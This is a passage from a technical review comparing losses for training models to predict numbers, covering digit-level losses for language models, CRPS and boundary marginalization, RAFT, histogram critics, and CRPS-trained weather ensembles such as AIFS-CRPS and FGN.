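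Zheng and colleagues compared losses with and without distance on seven mathematics benchmarks, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 52.8% with cross-entropy, 53.1% with DIST², 53.8% with the Wasserstein form of NTL and 55.4% with Digit Entropy Loss. Adding NTL's distances to the version of Digit Entropy Loss without extra weight for earlier digits lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 54.3%. On GSM8K, Digit Entropy Loss had the smallest mean error, 0.63 on a logarithmic scale. The two losses that count distance had larger errors (0.77 for DIST² and 0.78 for NTL) than cross-entropy (0.72).

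These comparisons don't show why the extra terms help. Digits are a small share of the tokens in a worked solution, and the terms may help simply by giving them more weight. A fair control would raise the weight of ordinary cross-entropy on digits by a similar amount. Chung and colleagues tried a mild version, with an extra weight of 0.1 on number tokens, and found mixed results. SMMD's term has a weight of 3, so their result is only weak evidence about why SMMD helps.

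### Sharper and flatter digit probabilities

Zheng and colleagues describe NTL's digit distributions as over-sharpened and those of DIST² as over-flattened. They measured the entropy of the digit probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain of one digit and 2.3 nats when all ten are equally likely. It was about 0.1 nats with cross-entropy loss, much lower with NTL and about 1.0 with DIST². These errors are in the same directions as in the test above, where the Wasserstein term gave the likelier digit too much probability and soft targets made the distribution flatter than the true one.

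The entropy for DIST² is higher than its formula suggests, though. With a weight of 0.1 and a digit that is certain, the prediction that minimizes the loss has an entropy of about 0.2. The soft target alone would give 1.07 for most digits, so that target seems to have dominated training in that experiment. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, describes the loss as replacing the single correct target rather than adding to it.

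Entropy alone can't show whether a distribution is too sharp or too flat. That requires comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the digits are right. These studies mainly measured exact-match accuracy and error size, not calibration. Zuo and colleagues, for example, present SMMD's more concentrated digit probabilities on clock images as an improvement.

That is reasonable for clocks and arithmetic, because each question has one correct answer and a perfect model would be certain of it. When the correct digit is certain, the Wasserstein term and cross-entropy have the same optimum, so it does no harm that the Wasserstein term is improper. But even a perfect model would be uncertain about a program's running time. Higher accuracy on arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that adding distance to the digit loss would improve forecasts.

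### Distance between digits and distance between numbers

Even a strictly proper digit loss measures the wrong distance for most purposes. Suppose the correct number is 500, and two models each give it a probability of 0.5. Model A puts the remaining 0.5 on 499 and model B puts it on 400, so B's wrong answer is 100 times as far from 500. Both models give 4 and 5 equal probability as the first digit, and both give probability 1 to the two zeros after a 5. Supervised training scores the later digits only after the correct first digit, so every digit loss gives the two models the same score.

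Digit distances can still help in some cases. Take the program that runs for 495 to 504 milliseconds, and the two flawed models with equal cross-entropy. The expected distance, summed over the three digits, is 2.1 for the correct distribution, 3.8 for the slightly wide forecast and 6.6 for the one with half its probability near 400 and 600. The digit term therefore penalises the worse model more, because starting the number with 40 instead of 49 is a large error in the second digit. But the worse model's excess over the correct distribution is only 2.6 times the other's, compared with 27 times under the CRPS of the whole number.

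Chung and colleagues try to reduce this problem in two ways. They weight the thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and they add a nearby number to each training example, such as 39 for a target of 40. However, the weights are far from the true place values, and one neighbour can't represent a whole distribution. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that, with one token per digit, SMMD may penalize near misses too heavily when several digits change at once. Zheng and colleagues also give earlier digits larger weights, but they list as a limitation that their method doesn't treat the digits of a number jointly.

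### Numbers used as labels

When a number is only a label, its distance from other numbers doesn't matter. Zheng and colleagues give addresses and serial numbers as examples, and Zuo and colleagues mention category IDs and codes. If a delivery is for room 301, a soft target would still teach the model to give room 302 some probability. If a model is unsure whether a code contains a 0 or a 9, the Wasserstein term would make it too confident in the more likely digit. A proper loss such as SMMD avoids both errors given enough data, but with limited data it still favours near misses, even where they are no better than other errors.

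In dates, the difference between two years is meaningful, but the difference between two month numbers can be misleading, because December (12) is followed by January (1). The Wasserstein form of NTL can use any table of distances between tokens, and Zausinger and colleagues suggest this for arithmetic that wraps around, as months do. But someone has to supply the right table for each kind of number, and the training code has to identify the kind before it computes the loss.

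Zheng and colleagues think training for distance may also conflict with what models have already learned about digits. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found that the internal representation of 0 was closer to that of 8 than to that of 1. This shows that digits have uses other than measurement, but not that training for distance is harmful when a number measures something.

Zausinger and colleagues are more optimistic, and write that "nothing speaks against" using their loss in pretraining. Their evidence is a reading-comprehension task in which the quality of the answers didn't change. Only 1.5% of the answer tokens in that task were numbers, so the result shows that the loss doesn't harm ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether the loss is harmless for codes and dates. A developer who fine-tunes a model on running times can apply the loss only to the answers, where every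 number is a measurement. Pretraining text doesn't mark which numbers are measurements, and the published losses apply to every token identified as a number.

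## Training on the score of the whole number

A loss on the complete number can treat 499 and 500 as close even though they share no digits. Yan and colleagues compute such a loss from cumulative probabilities, which they get from the digit probabilities as described earlier. They call the method boundary marginalization. They used it to train a language model on the CRPS and compared the result with ordinary cross-entropy training.

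### One pass for each threshold

As long as all numerals have the same length, each threshold takes only one pass through the model. To find the chance that a program finishes within 520 milliseconds, the training code appends the digits 5 and 2 to the prompt and reads the model's probabilities for the first digit, for the second digit after a 5, and for the third digit after 52. A number is at most 520 if its first digit is below 5, if it starts with 5 and its second digit is below 2, or if it is 520 itself, so the chance is the sum of the probabilities of these three cases.

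| Numbers up to 520 | Probability |
|---|---|
| First digit below 5 | 0.70 |
| First digit 5, second digit 0 or 1 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.150 |
| 520 itself | 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| Total | 0.855 |

The model therefore gives the program a 14.5% chance of exceeding a 520-millisecond budget. A six-digit threshold still takes one pass and adds three digits to the end of the prompt.

If the program takes 449 milliseconds, the correct cumulative probability at 520 is 1, and this threshold adds (1 − 0.855)² = 0.021 to the CRPS. The full score is the sum of such terms over all 999 thresholds from 0 to 998. To save computation, Yan and colleagues pick a few thresholds at random and scale up the result. With a single threshold, the scaling factor is 999, so a draw of 520 gives an estimate of 21.0. A draw of 990, where almost any forecast is right, gives an estimate near zero. Each estimate can be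 far off, but the average over all possible draws is exactly the CRPS. The estimated gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, is also exact on average, as long as the choice of thresholds doesn't depend on those parameters.

The score reflects distance only over many training steps, as the threshold varies. Probability on 530 and probability on 900 both count as above a threshold of 520, but when the threshold falls between 530 and 900, only the probability on 900 counts as an error.

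### Cross-entropy against the CRPS

For the comparison, Yan and colleagues generated 8,000 training examples with exact labels. Each outcome came from a distribution with two peaks, whose positions, widths and weights depended on an input between −1 and 1. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, predicted the outcome on a grid of 10,000 values. They trained it three times with each loss, for up to 2,250 updates, and kept the version from each run with the best CRPS on separate validation examples. The CRPS runs used two random thresholds per example. A third loss used thresholds drawn in the same way but applied the log score to each yes-or-no forecast.

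| Training loss | Test CRPS | Distribution error (thousandths) | Test log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.2165 | 3.4 | 7.84 |
| CRPS at two thresholds | 0.2197 | 5.8 | 8.16 |
| Log score at two thresholds | 0.2219 | 6.9 | 8.18 |

The distribution error is the squared difference between the predicted and true cumulative probabilities, summed over the whole range, which equals the excess expected CRPS. Most of the test CRPS is unavoidable, because even a perfect model would score about 0.213. Models trained with cross-entropy scored about 1.6% above that minimum, and models trained with CRPS scored about 2.7% above it. The difference between the two losses is roughly twice the standard deviation between runs, so cross-entropy is likely better, but three runs per loss are too few to be certain.

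A model trained on the log score can get a better CRPS than one trained on the CRPS itself, because the true distribution is the optimum under both scores. The better loss to train on is whichever brings the model closer to that distribution with the available examples and updates. When the model can represent the true distribution, the log score usually needs fewer examples to reach the same precision. For example, when fitting a bell curve to a large set of observations, minimizing the CRPS takes about 5% more observations than minimizing the log score to locate the centre equally precisely, and about 24% more to estimate the standard deviation.

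Random thresholds waste further information. Suppose a model has learned that a program takes between 495 and 504 milliseconds, with all ten values equally likely. Its cumulative probability is exactly right at all but nine of the 999 thresholds. Two random thresholds miss all nine about 98% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the example, whereas cross-entropy trains every digit each time. The outcomes in the experiment were more spread out, so fewer draws were wasted, but the CRPS runs still learned slowly. Their best versions came after 1,900 to 2,050 updates, close to the end of training, compared with 750 to 800 for cross-entropy. The third loss also used two thresholds and did even worse, so the thresholds may have hurt more than the squared error did.

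A better estimate of the CRPS might close the gap. The pass for 520 also contains the cumulative probabilities at 26 other thresholds, including 99, 199 and 509, which the estimate doesn't use. Yan and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every loss and didn't tune it. More importantly, the model had plenty of data to learn a fairly simple pattern. The two scores differ most when a model has too few examples or can't represent the true distribution, and Yan and colleagues tested neither case. Their result gives a developer with exact labels no reason to abandon cross-entropy, but an experiment with one small model and synthetic data can't settle the question for real forecasts.

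### Rounded labels and timeouts

Boundary marginalization made a larger difference when the labels were inexact. If someone rounds a running time to the nearest ten and reports 450 milliseconds, the true time was between 445 and 454. Cross-entropy on the numeral 450 teaches the model that running times end in 0. Yan and colleagues instead compute the total probability of the range, which takes two passes, one for each end. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to numbers starting with 44, of which 60% end in 5 or more, and 0.12 to numbers starting with 45, of which half end in 4 or less. The range has a probability of 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24, and the loss is −ln 0.24 = 1.43. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the 0.24 within the range.

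A timeout works the same way. If a tester stops a program after 600 milliseconds, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to times above 600. This is still a log score and gives no credit for distance, but it uses exactly what the tester observed.

Developers usually discard such labels or replace each one with a single number. Yan and colleagues compared both practices with the range loss on three kinds of data. The first is the same synthetic data as before, except that most or all labels are now rounded or only indicate whether the outcome exceeded some value. The second contains 14,850 heart-safety measurements of candidate drugs, and about 30% of the training labels are bounds. The third contains running times of programs for graphics chips, with artificial timeouts on 45% of the training examples and exact times for testing. Lower is better in every row.

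| Data and measure | Range loss | Discard | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, about 10% exact: distribution error (thousandths) | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| Synthetic, none exact: distribution error (thousandths) | 6.8 | not possible | 34.1 |
| Drug measurements: log score | 4.68 | 5.08 | 4.96 |
| Running times: CRPS (microseconds) | 8.26 | 8.87 | 10.23 |
| Chance of exceeding a time budget: Brier score | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.194 |

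On running times, the range loss lowered the CRPS by 7% compared with discarding the timeouts, or by 10% when computed on the logarithm of the time. A newer model with 4 billion parameters showed similar gains of 5% and 11%. Replacing labels was often worse than discarding them, because the model learned to predict the replacements. But on the drug data, discarding the bounds gave a worse log score over all reports than replacing them. On the exact measurements alone, discarding did best, with a log score of 6.79, against 6.86 for the range loss and 7.00 for replacing.

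The range loss assumes that how people report a value gives no information about it beyond the range itself. This assumption fails if a tester stops programs early when they look stuck, because those programs would probably have run longer than others that were still going at the same point. Updates took up to 10% longer than with cross-entropy when the prompt had 256 tokens, and up to 47% longer when it had 1,024. Increasing the number of possible values from a hundred to a million made almost no difference to the update time.

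### Squared error on the mean

Another way to count distance between whole numbers is to grade only the model's mean prediction. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, changed only how a trained model answers. A model that has to give one number, and will lose the square of its error, should give the mean of its distribution instead of the likeliest value. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, then used the same mean in training. Their loss, RAFT, is

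(y − Σ v p(v))²

where *y* is the correct value, and *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for each value *v* on a list of candidates.

The main tests of RAFT used ratings from 0 to 5, with the digits 1 to 5 as candidates. Google's Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews of wireless products. Its root mean squared error was 0.70 after ordinary cross-entropy training, and 0.67 when it answered with the mean of its predicted distribution. A separate output layer trained on squared error reached 0.51, and RAFT reached 0.47. On a sentence-similarity test, RAFT's lead over cross-entropy with the mean was much smaller (0.54 against 0.57).

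The review results count against cross-entropy. With the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, answering with the mean raised the error from 0.78 to 0.86. If the model's probabilities had been right, the mean would have had the lowest possible squared error, so cross-entropy must have left them substantially wrong. Lukasik and colleagues point to the weakness described earlier, that cross-entropy hardly penalizes a model for putting a little probability on distant numbers.

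RAFT's loss depends only on the mean of the model's predicted distribution. Suppose one product gets three stars from everyone, and another gets one star from half its buyers and five from the rest. Both have a mean of 3, so a model that confuses the two gets the same loss as one that tells them apart. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the list of candidates needs only the smallest and largest possible values to reach the best mean, since a mixture of 1 and 5 can produce any mean in between. In the terms used earlier, squared error on the mean is proper but not strictly proper. Even if a model trained this way predicts the mean very well, its probabilities can be a poor guide to its uncertainty.

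*REAL* (2026), which deals with models that grade other models' answers, adds a weighted cross-entropy term to RAFT. This makes the score for the number strictly proper again, because only the true distribution minimizes both parts. A practical difficulty is that RAFT has to score every candidate value. For translation scores from 0 to 100, *RELISH* (2026) ran RAFT with only eleven candidates, the multiples of ten, which can express any mean in the range but not a detailed distribution.

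Writing the answer as digits still had an advantage over a separate output layer, because it used what the model had learned in pretraining. When Lukasik and colleagues started the 2-billion-parameter model from random weights, RAFT's error on the wireless reviews rose to 1.85, while the separate layer's rose only to 0.94.

### Ordered categories and the Cramér distance

Many other networks predict ordered values, such as star ratings or age groups, by giving each category a probability. The squared earth mover's loss sums the squared differences between the predicted and correct cumulative probabilities. When there is one correct category, this loss is the ranked probability score, so it is strictly proper. Without the squares, it becomes the average distance between the prediction and the correct category, which favours overconfident predictions, as the Wasserstein loss on digits does.

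Cumulative-link models build order into the network's output instead. The network computes one number *s* for each input, and the probability of being in category *k* or below is

P(Y ≤ k) = σ(cₖ − s)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the cut-points *c*ₖ are the same for every input. Raising *s* shifts probability towards higher categories. Developers can train such a model with the ordinary log score, since the formula already keeps the categories in order. But one number can't describe both the level and the spread. If two products have the same predicted mean rating, the model has to predict the same distribution for both, even if buyers agree about one and are divided about the other.

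The Wasserstein distance between two distributions adds up the absolute gaps between their cumulative probabilities, while the Cramér distance adds up the squared gaps. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) explains that this difference matters because training uses only samples from the true distribution.

Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If training compares the prediction with one flip at a time, the average Wasserstein distance is lowest for a prediction of 100% heads. With six flips at a time, the best prediction is 67%, which is still wrong. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, even five flips lead to a prediction of 100%. This happens because the Wasserstein distance here is the absolute error, whose average is lowest at the median of the observed frequencies. The Cramér distance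 uses squared error, whose average is lowest at their mean, the true probability, so it has the correct optimum with any number of flips. With a single outcome, the Cramér distance is the CRPS.

Bellemare and colleagues also trained a network to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, using 90 features of the recording. Training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest root mean squared error and average distance to the true year, but training on cross-entropy gave a slightly better log score. They conclude that the Cramér distance is preferable when the similarity between outcomes matters.

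Differences between the experiments may explain why this result appears to contradict Yan and colleagues. With only 90 possible years, a network can compute the loss at every threshold, which avoids the noise from sampling thresholds at random. The real song data may also have been harder to fit than the synthetic examples, and a distance-sensitive loss helps more when errors remain. The test measures also favour the Cramér distance, because they reward accurate central predictions. One of them, the average distance to the outcome, is improper and would reward a model for reporting less uncertainty than it has.

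### Histograms with smoothed targets

Cross-entropy has done better against squared error than against the CRPS. In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect, and developers usually train it on squared error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced the single output with a histogram and trained it with cross-entropy. The version that worked best, HL-Gauss, uses a narrow bell curve around the correct value as the target. With their usual settings, a value in the middle of a bin puts 50% of the target in that bin, 23% in each neighbour and 2% in each of the next two. The prediction is the histogram's mean.

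HL-Gauss improved scores by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% in simulated robot grasping. A target that put probability only on the two nearest bins did worse than squared error when agents learned Atari games by playing, so cross-entropy alone doesn't explain the gain. The histogram alone doesn't explain it either, because training its mean on squared error brought no improvement. The best bell curve covered about the same range of values with 21 bins as with 201, which suggests that numerical closeness itself helped. Much of the benefit also seems to come from coping with noise, because HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well when Farebrother and colleagues removed the random element from the games.

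Later studies qualify these explanations. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) reports that a suitable histogram can help even with a regression loss. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for cross-entropy's success. They find that mean absolute error is a better guide than mean squared error to the quality of an agent's decisions, and show that cross-entropy corresponds more closely to mean absolute error.

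*Start Classifying* (2026) applies HL-Gauss to language models. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a second network, the critic, estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with several kinds of critic and measured its average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Critic's training target | Average accuracy |
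|---|---|
| Histogram, one bin | 14.9% |
| Two categories, right or wrong | 15.5% |
| Single number, squared error | 15.9% |
| Histogram, two nearest bins | 17.6% |
| Histogram, smoothed (HL-Gauss) | 18.7% |

Each answer is either right or wrong, so training on squared error amounts to training on the Brier score. But on a shared set of unfinished answers, the HL-Gauss critic had a Brier score 19% lower (better) than the critic trained on squared error. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, too, the loss that matched the test measure didn't produce the best result on it.

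These gains concern the mean, and a smoothed histogram is a poor source of uncertainty estimates. Even when a value is certain, a model trained on HL-Gauss targets minimizes its loss by putting half its probability in the wrong bins. Histograms also need a range fixed in advance, and *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that values outside it cause errors. For a developer who already has a language model, digits may be the better choice. When Yan and colleagues trained both kinds of output on the same running times and timeouts, digits had a CRPS of 8.26 microseconds, compared with 8.99 for a 256-bin histogram. On the 4-billion-parameter model, digits had a CRPS of 8.40 and the histogram 8.78.

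### Time-series models

Amazon's Chronos models forecast many kinds of time series without further training. The original Chronos sorted values into bins and learned to predict the next bin with cross-entropy, much as a language model predicts the next token. *Chronos-2* (2025) instead predicts quantiles and is trained on the sum of their pinball losses. According to *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), it predicts 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. Since the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, Chronos-2 is trained on an approximation of the CRPS.

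The switch suits this kind of model because a quantile can take any value, so the developer doesn't have to choose bins, and the model can give a range of outcomes without generating many samples. Chronos-2 also rescales each series before computing the loss, so series with large numbers don't dominate the average. But the switch is weak evidence of which loss trains better, because Chronos-2 also has a different architecture and learns from related series and outside variables. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers would have to train the same network on the same data with each loss.

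## What weather forecasting learned from training on the CRPS

Weather forecasters have fitted models to the CRPS for two decades, starting with small statistical corrections and now including neural networks that predict the whole atmosphere. They usually express uncertainty through an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or include random changes to the model. Each forecast, called a member, serves as a sample from a predictive distribution. Members of physics-based ensembles tend to be too similar, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often.

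### Correcting ensembles

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replaced the raw ensemble with a bell curve. For five members X₁ to X₅ with variance S², the curve has

mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + b₅X₅ and variance = c + dS²

Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the most recent 40 days of forecasts and observations, choosing the values with the lowest average CRPS. They called this minimum CRPS estimation. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which minimises the average log score. They compared the two methods on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, using ranges that should contain the observation 66.7% of the time.

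| Quantity and method | Coverage | Average width | Log score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 2.326 |
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 2.490 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 2.487 |

Maximum likelihood made the predicted temperature ranges too wide. Gneiting and colleagues attribute this to the log score penalising large misses more heavily than the CRPS does, so that a few large misses in the training data widen every range. Minimum CRPS estimation also had a marginally better log score on new data, although maximum likelihood optimises that score on the training data. Yan and colleagues found the reverse with a language model, where training with cross-entropy gave the better CRPS.

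The method spread quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested several ways of calibrating its ensemble, and this kind of correction gave the best results for every quantity.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, tested whether the bell curve was the problem. They corrected temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe using both maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS. At an Alpine site, the 90% ranges from maximum likelihood contained too many observations at some lead times, and those from minimum CRPS contained too few. When they replaced the bell curve with a Student's t distribution, which allows heavier tails, the two methods gave almost the same ranges, and both were much better calibrated.

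A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree on 90% of days and 5 degrees on the rest, and the forecaster can't tell the days apart. If she must use one bell curve for every day, the best standard deviation is 1.84 degrees under the log score and 1.17 degrees under the CRPS. Her 90% ranges then contain the outcome 94% of the time under the log score and 88% under the CRPS. For 50% ranges, the figures are 73% and 53%. The CRPS gives better ranges for ordinary days, but no single bell curve fits both kinds of day.

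Gebetsberger and colleagues also simulated data from a known distribution. When they fitted the right kind of distribution, minimizing the CRPS and maximizing the likelihood both recovered the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less from one simulation to the next. They therefore don't recommend one method over the other, and treat a disagreement between the two as a sign that the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong.

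### Training a network on two samples

Neural weather models predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next step. The first successful ones minimised squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might pass north or south of a city, the average forecast has weak winds along both tracks, which won't happen. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first models trained on the CRPS instead. The model adds random noise to the network's inputs, so each run from the same starting conditions gives a different forecast. The loss compares two such forecasts with the weather that followed and with each other.

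With so few samples, it matters how the training code estimates the CRPS. For K samples x₁ to x_K and an outcome y, the plain estimate is

(1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2K²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum runs over K² pairs, but K of them pair a sample with itself and contribute zero. On average, the spread term is therefore only (K − 1)/K of its correct size, which is 1/2 for two samples and 11/12 for twelve. This term rewards spread, so when it is too small, a network can lower the loss by making its forecasts too similar.

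The fair CRPS removes the bias by replacing K² with K(K − 1), the number of pairs of different samples. To see how large the bias is, suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is a bell curve with the right centre. If the spread term is r times its correct size, the best standard deviation to predict is r/√(2 − r²). The table also includes the almost fair CRPS, a compromise that ECMWF uses.

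| Samples | Estimate | Size of spread term | Best standard deviation | True coverage of 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 0.500 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 2 | Almost fair | 0.975 | 0.95 | 88% |
| 12 | Plain | 0.917 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 12 | Almost fair | 0.996 | 0.99 | 90% |
| Any | Fair | 1 | 1 | 90% |

*TEMPER* (2026), a time-series model, still trains on a plain estimate of the CRPS. This does little harm if the number of samples is large.

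With two samples, the fair CRPS is zero when the outcome falls between them, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. If the temperature is 20 degrees, samples of 18 and 23 score 0, and samples of 22 and 25 score 2. The score penalizes excess width only when both samples land on the same side of the outcome, so a single comparison gives little evidence of whether the forecast is too wide. The score is right only on average over many comparisons.

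Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, ECMWF's report on its own model, were worried about a special case of the fair CRPS. If all samples but one equal the outcome exactly, the remaining sample can take any value without changing the score. In the example, samples of 20 and 60 would also score 0. A model that often produced such outlying samples would still have a worse average score, but training on this example would not correct them. Exact matches are more likely when the computer stores numbers with only 16 bits, as it often does to save time. Lang and colleagues therefore use 95% of the fair CRPS plus 5% of the plain one. The sample of 60 then adds 0.5 to the loss, but the combined loss slightly favors narrow forecasts.

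Kochkov and colleagues point out that extra samples reduce only the noise from the forecasts, not the noise from having a single observed outcome. With a fixed amount of computing, they got more from adding starting dates than from adding samples for the same date.

### Results of the CRPS-trained models

Kochkov and colleagues' model, NeuralGCM, combines a conventional solver for large-scale air flow with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. Lang and colleagues' AIFS-CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN are neural networks throughout. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN. The newest model, described in *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026), gets its randomness by switching off random parts of the network in each run.

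The main alternative is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic weather map over many passes through the network. Google DeepMind's *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) was the first neural model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In the table, a target is one weather variable at one lead time and, where relevant, one altitude.

| Model | Training loss | Samples in training | Main result |
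|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Fair CRPS, locally and for large-scale patterns | 2 | After day 2, CRPS below or within 1% of the physics-based ensemble's for almost all targets |
| AIFS-CRPS | Almost fair CRPS | 2 or 4 | Scores 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble's for most variables above the surface |
| FGN | Fair CRPS | 2 | CRPS 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average, and lower on 99.9% of targets |
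| Sonny-ENS | Fair CRPS | 2 | CRPS 8.3% lower than the physics-based ensemble's on average |
| GenCast | Diffusion | not applicable | Better than the physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |

The loss explains only part of FGN's lead over GenCast, because FGN also averages over four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. But when Alet and colleagues trained a single, smaller network only on one-step forecasts, it still beat GenCast on almost every target. FGN also needs only one pass through the network per step, so it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) gives the same speed advantage as a reason to prefer CRPS training to generative models such as diffusion.

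Sonny-ENS shows how little computing power this training now needs. Cheon trained the network first on ordinary forecast error, then on the CRPS for only five passes through the data, and finally on forecasts several steps long. This took 2.7 days on one older-generation graphics processor, whereas AIFS-CRPS took 896 processor-days on a newer one. FGN still has a 6.3% lower CRPS than Sonny-ENS. Part of Sonny-ENS's lead over the physics-based ensemble comes from better starting data, a reconstruction of past weather that isn't available in real time. When Cheon started it from operational data instead, its CRPS was 9% to 14% higher on the first day, but the difference nearly disappeared after day 10.

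A proper training loss did not guarantee calibrated forecasts. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables. Its members all started from the same conditions in training, but in the test they started from the varied conditions that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues think this variation was too large for the more accurate neural model, and early tests with less variation gave better calibration. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that a later version of NeuralGCM predicted rainfall better than the physics-based ensemble on all 15 days, but its coarse grid made it worse on other variables.

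ECMWF put an ensemble based on AIFS-CRPS into operation in July 2025, alongside its physics-based one. It also has an experimental machine-learning model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). Google runs an operational version of GenCast as WeatherNext Gen, and in November 2025 it released WeatherNext 2, which uses FGN. These systems still depend on physics-based models to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

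### Quantities that vary together

A flood forecast depends on the total rain over a river basin. Suppose a forecast gives each of two gauges an equal chance of recording 0 or 20 millimetres, and the town floods if the total reaches 40. The forecast chance of a flood is 50% if the gauges always agree, 25% if they are independent and zero if they always differ. All three versions of the forecast have the same CRPS at each gauge.

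Gneiting and Raftery's energy score does distinguish them, but it can be insensitive to wrong correlations. For example, suppose two temperatures each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. A forecast that gets both bell curves right but assumes no correlation has an expected energy score only 2.9% above the best possible. A forecast with the right correlation but double the standard deviations has one 16% above the best possible. A test with enough forecasts can detect a 2.9% difference, but a network trained on the energy score improves its score only slightly by correcting its correlations while larger errors remain.

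Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to address this. For each pair of quantities, it compares the observed difference with the difference that the forecast predicts, usually after taking square roots:

(√|y₁ − y₂| − E√|X₁ − X₂|)²

With several quantities, the score adds these terms over all pairs. In the temperature example, the forecast without correlation predicts too large a difference between the two temperatures. Its expected variogram score is 0.182, more than twice the best possible value of 0.077. But the score depends only on differences, so it doesn't penalize a forecast for being 10 degrees too warm in both places. The score is proper but not strictly proper, and forecasters need to use it with other scores. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), for example, reports it with the CRPS and the energy score.

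NeuralGCM handles the problem by also applying the CRPS to combinations of values. Its loss scores each location and the strength of wave patterns that extend across the globe, and Kochkov and colleagues found the large-scale patterns critical for good performance. The rain gauges show why this works. If the gauges always agree, a forecast that they will agree has an expected CRPS of 10 for the total, compared with 20 for a forecast that exactly one will be wet. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (2025) takes a related approach in AIFS-CRPS, applying the almost fair CRPS at several spatial scales.

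FGN's loss contains no such terms and scores each variable at each location separately, yet the forecasts have realistic correlations. Alet and colleagues tested this by scoring averages and maxima over regions between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's for the averages and 7.5% lower for the maxima, although GenCast learns the joint distribution directly. FGN was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted wind components.

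The likely explanation is how randomness enters the network. Each forecast step has about 87 million output values, but all the randomness comes from 32 random numbers, which affect every location through the same learned parameters. A change in one of these numbers that makes Paris warmer will usually alter the forecast for London too. Alet and colleagues speculate that, under this constraint, the easiest way to predict every location well is to learn how the locations vary together. The loss alone does not ensure this, because, as they note, a separate model for each location could minimise the same CRPS without capturing any correlation. Some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, which may mean the constraint is slightly too tight.

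### What carries over to language models

The correction for small samples applies to any model that gives several numeric answers to one question, so it also matters when developers turn a CRPS estimate into a reward. The special case that led ECMWF to the almost fair version is probably more common with language models, because they often give the same round number many times, while two temperature forecasts rarely match the outcome to the last decimal place.

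The success of these weather models is much weaker evidence that the CRPS trains better than cross-entropy, the usual loss for a language model. A network like FGN produces samples but no probability for a complete weather map, so its developers can't easily train it on cross-entropy. The direct comparisons come from the statistical corrections, where the CRPS did better mainly because a bell curve was the wrong shape. A language model that writes numbers as digits can represent a distribution of any shape, so that reason for preferring the CRPS doesn't apply to it.

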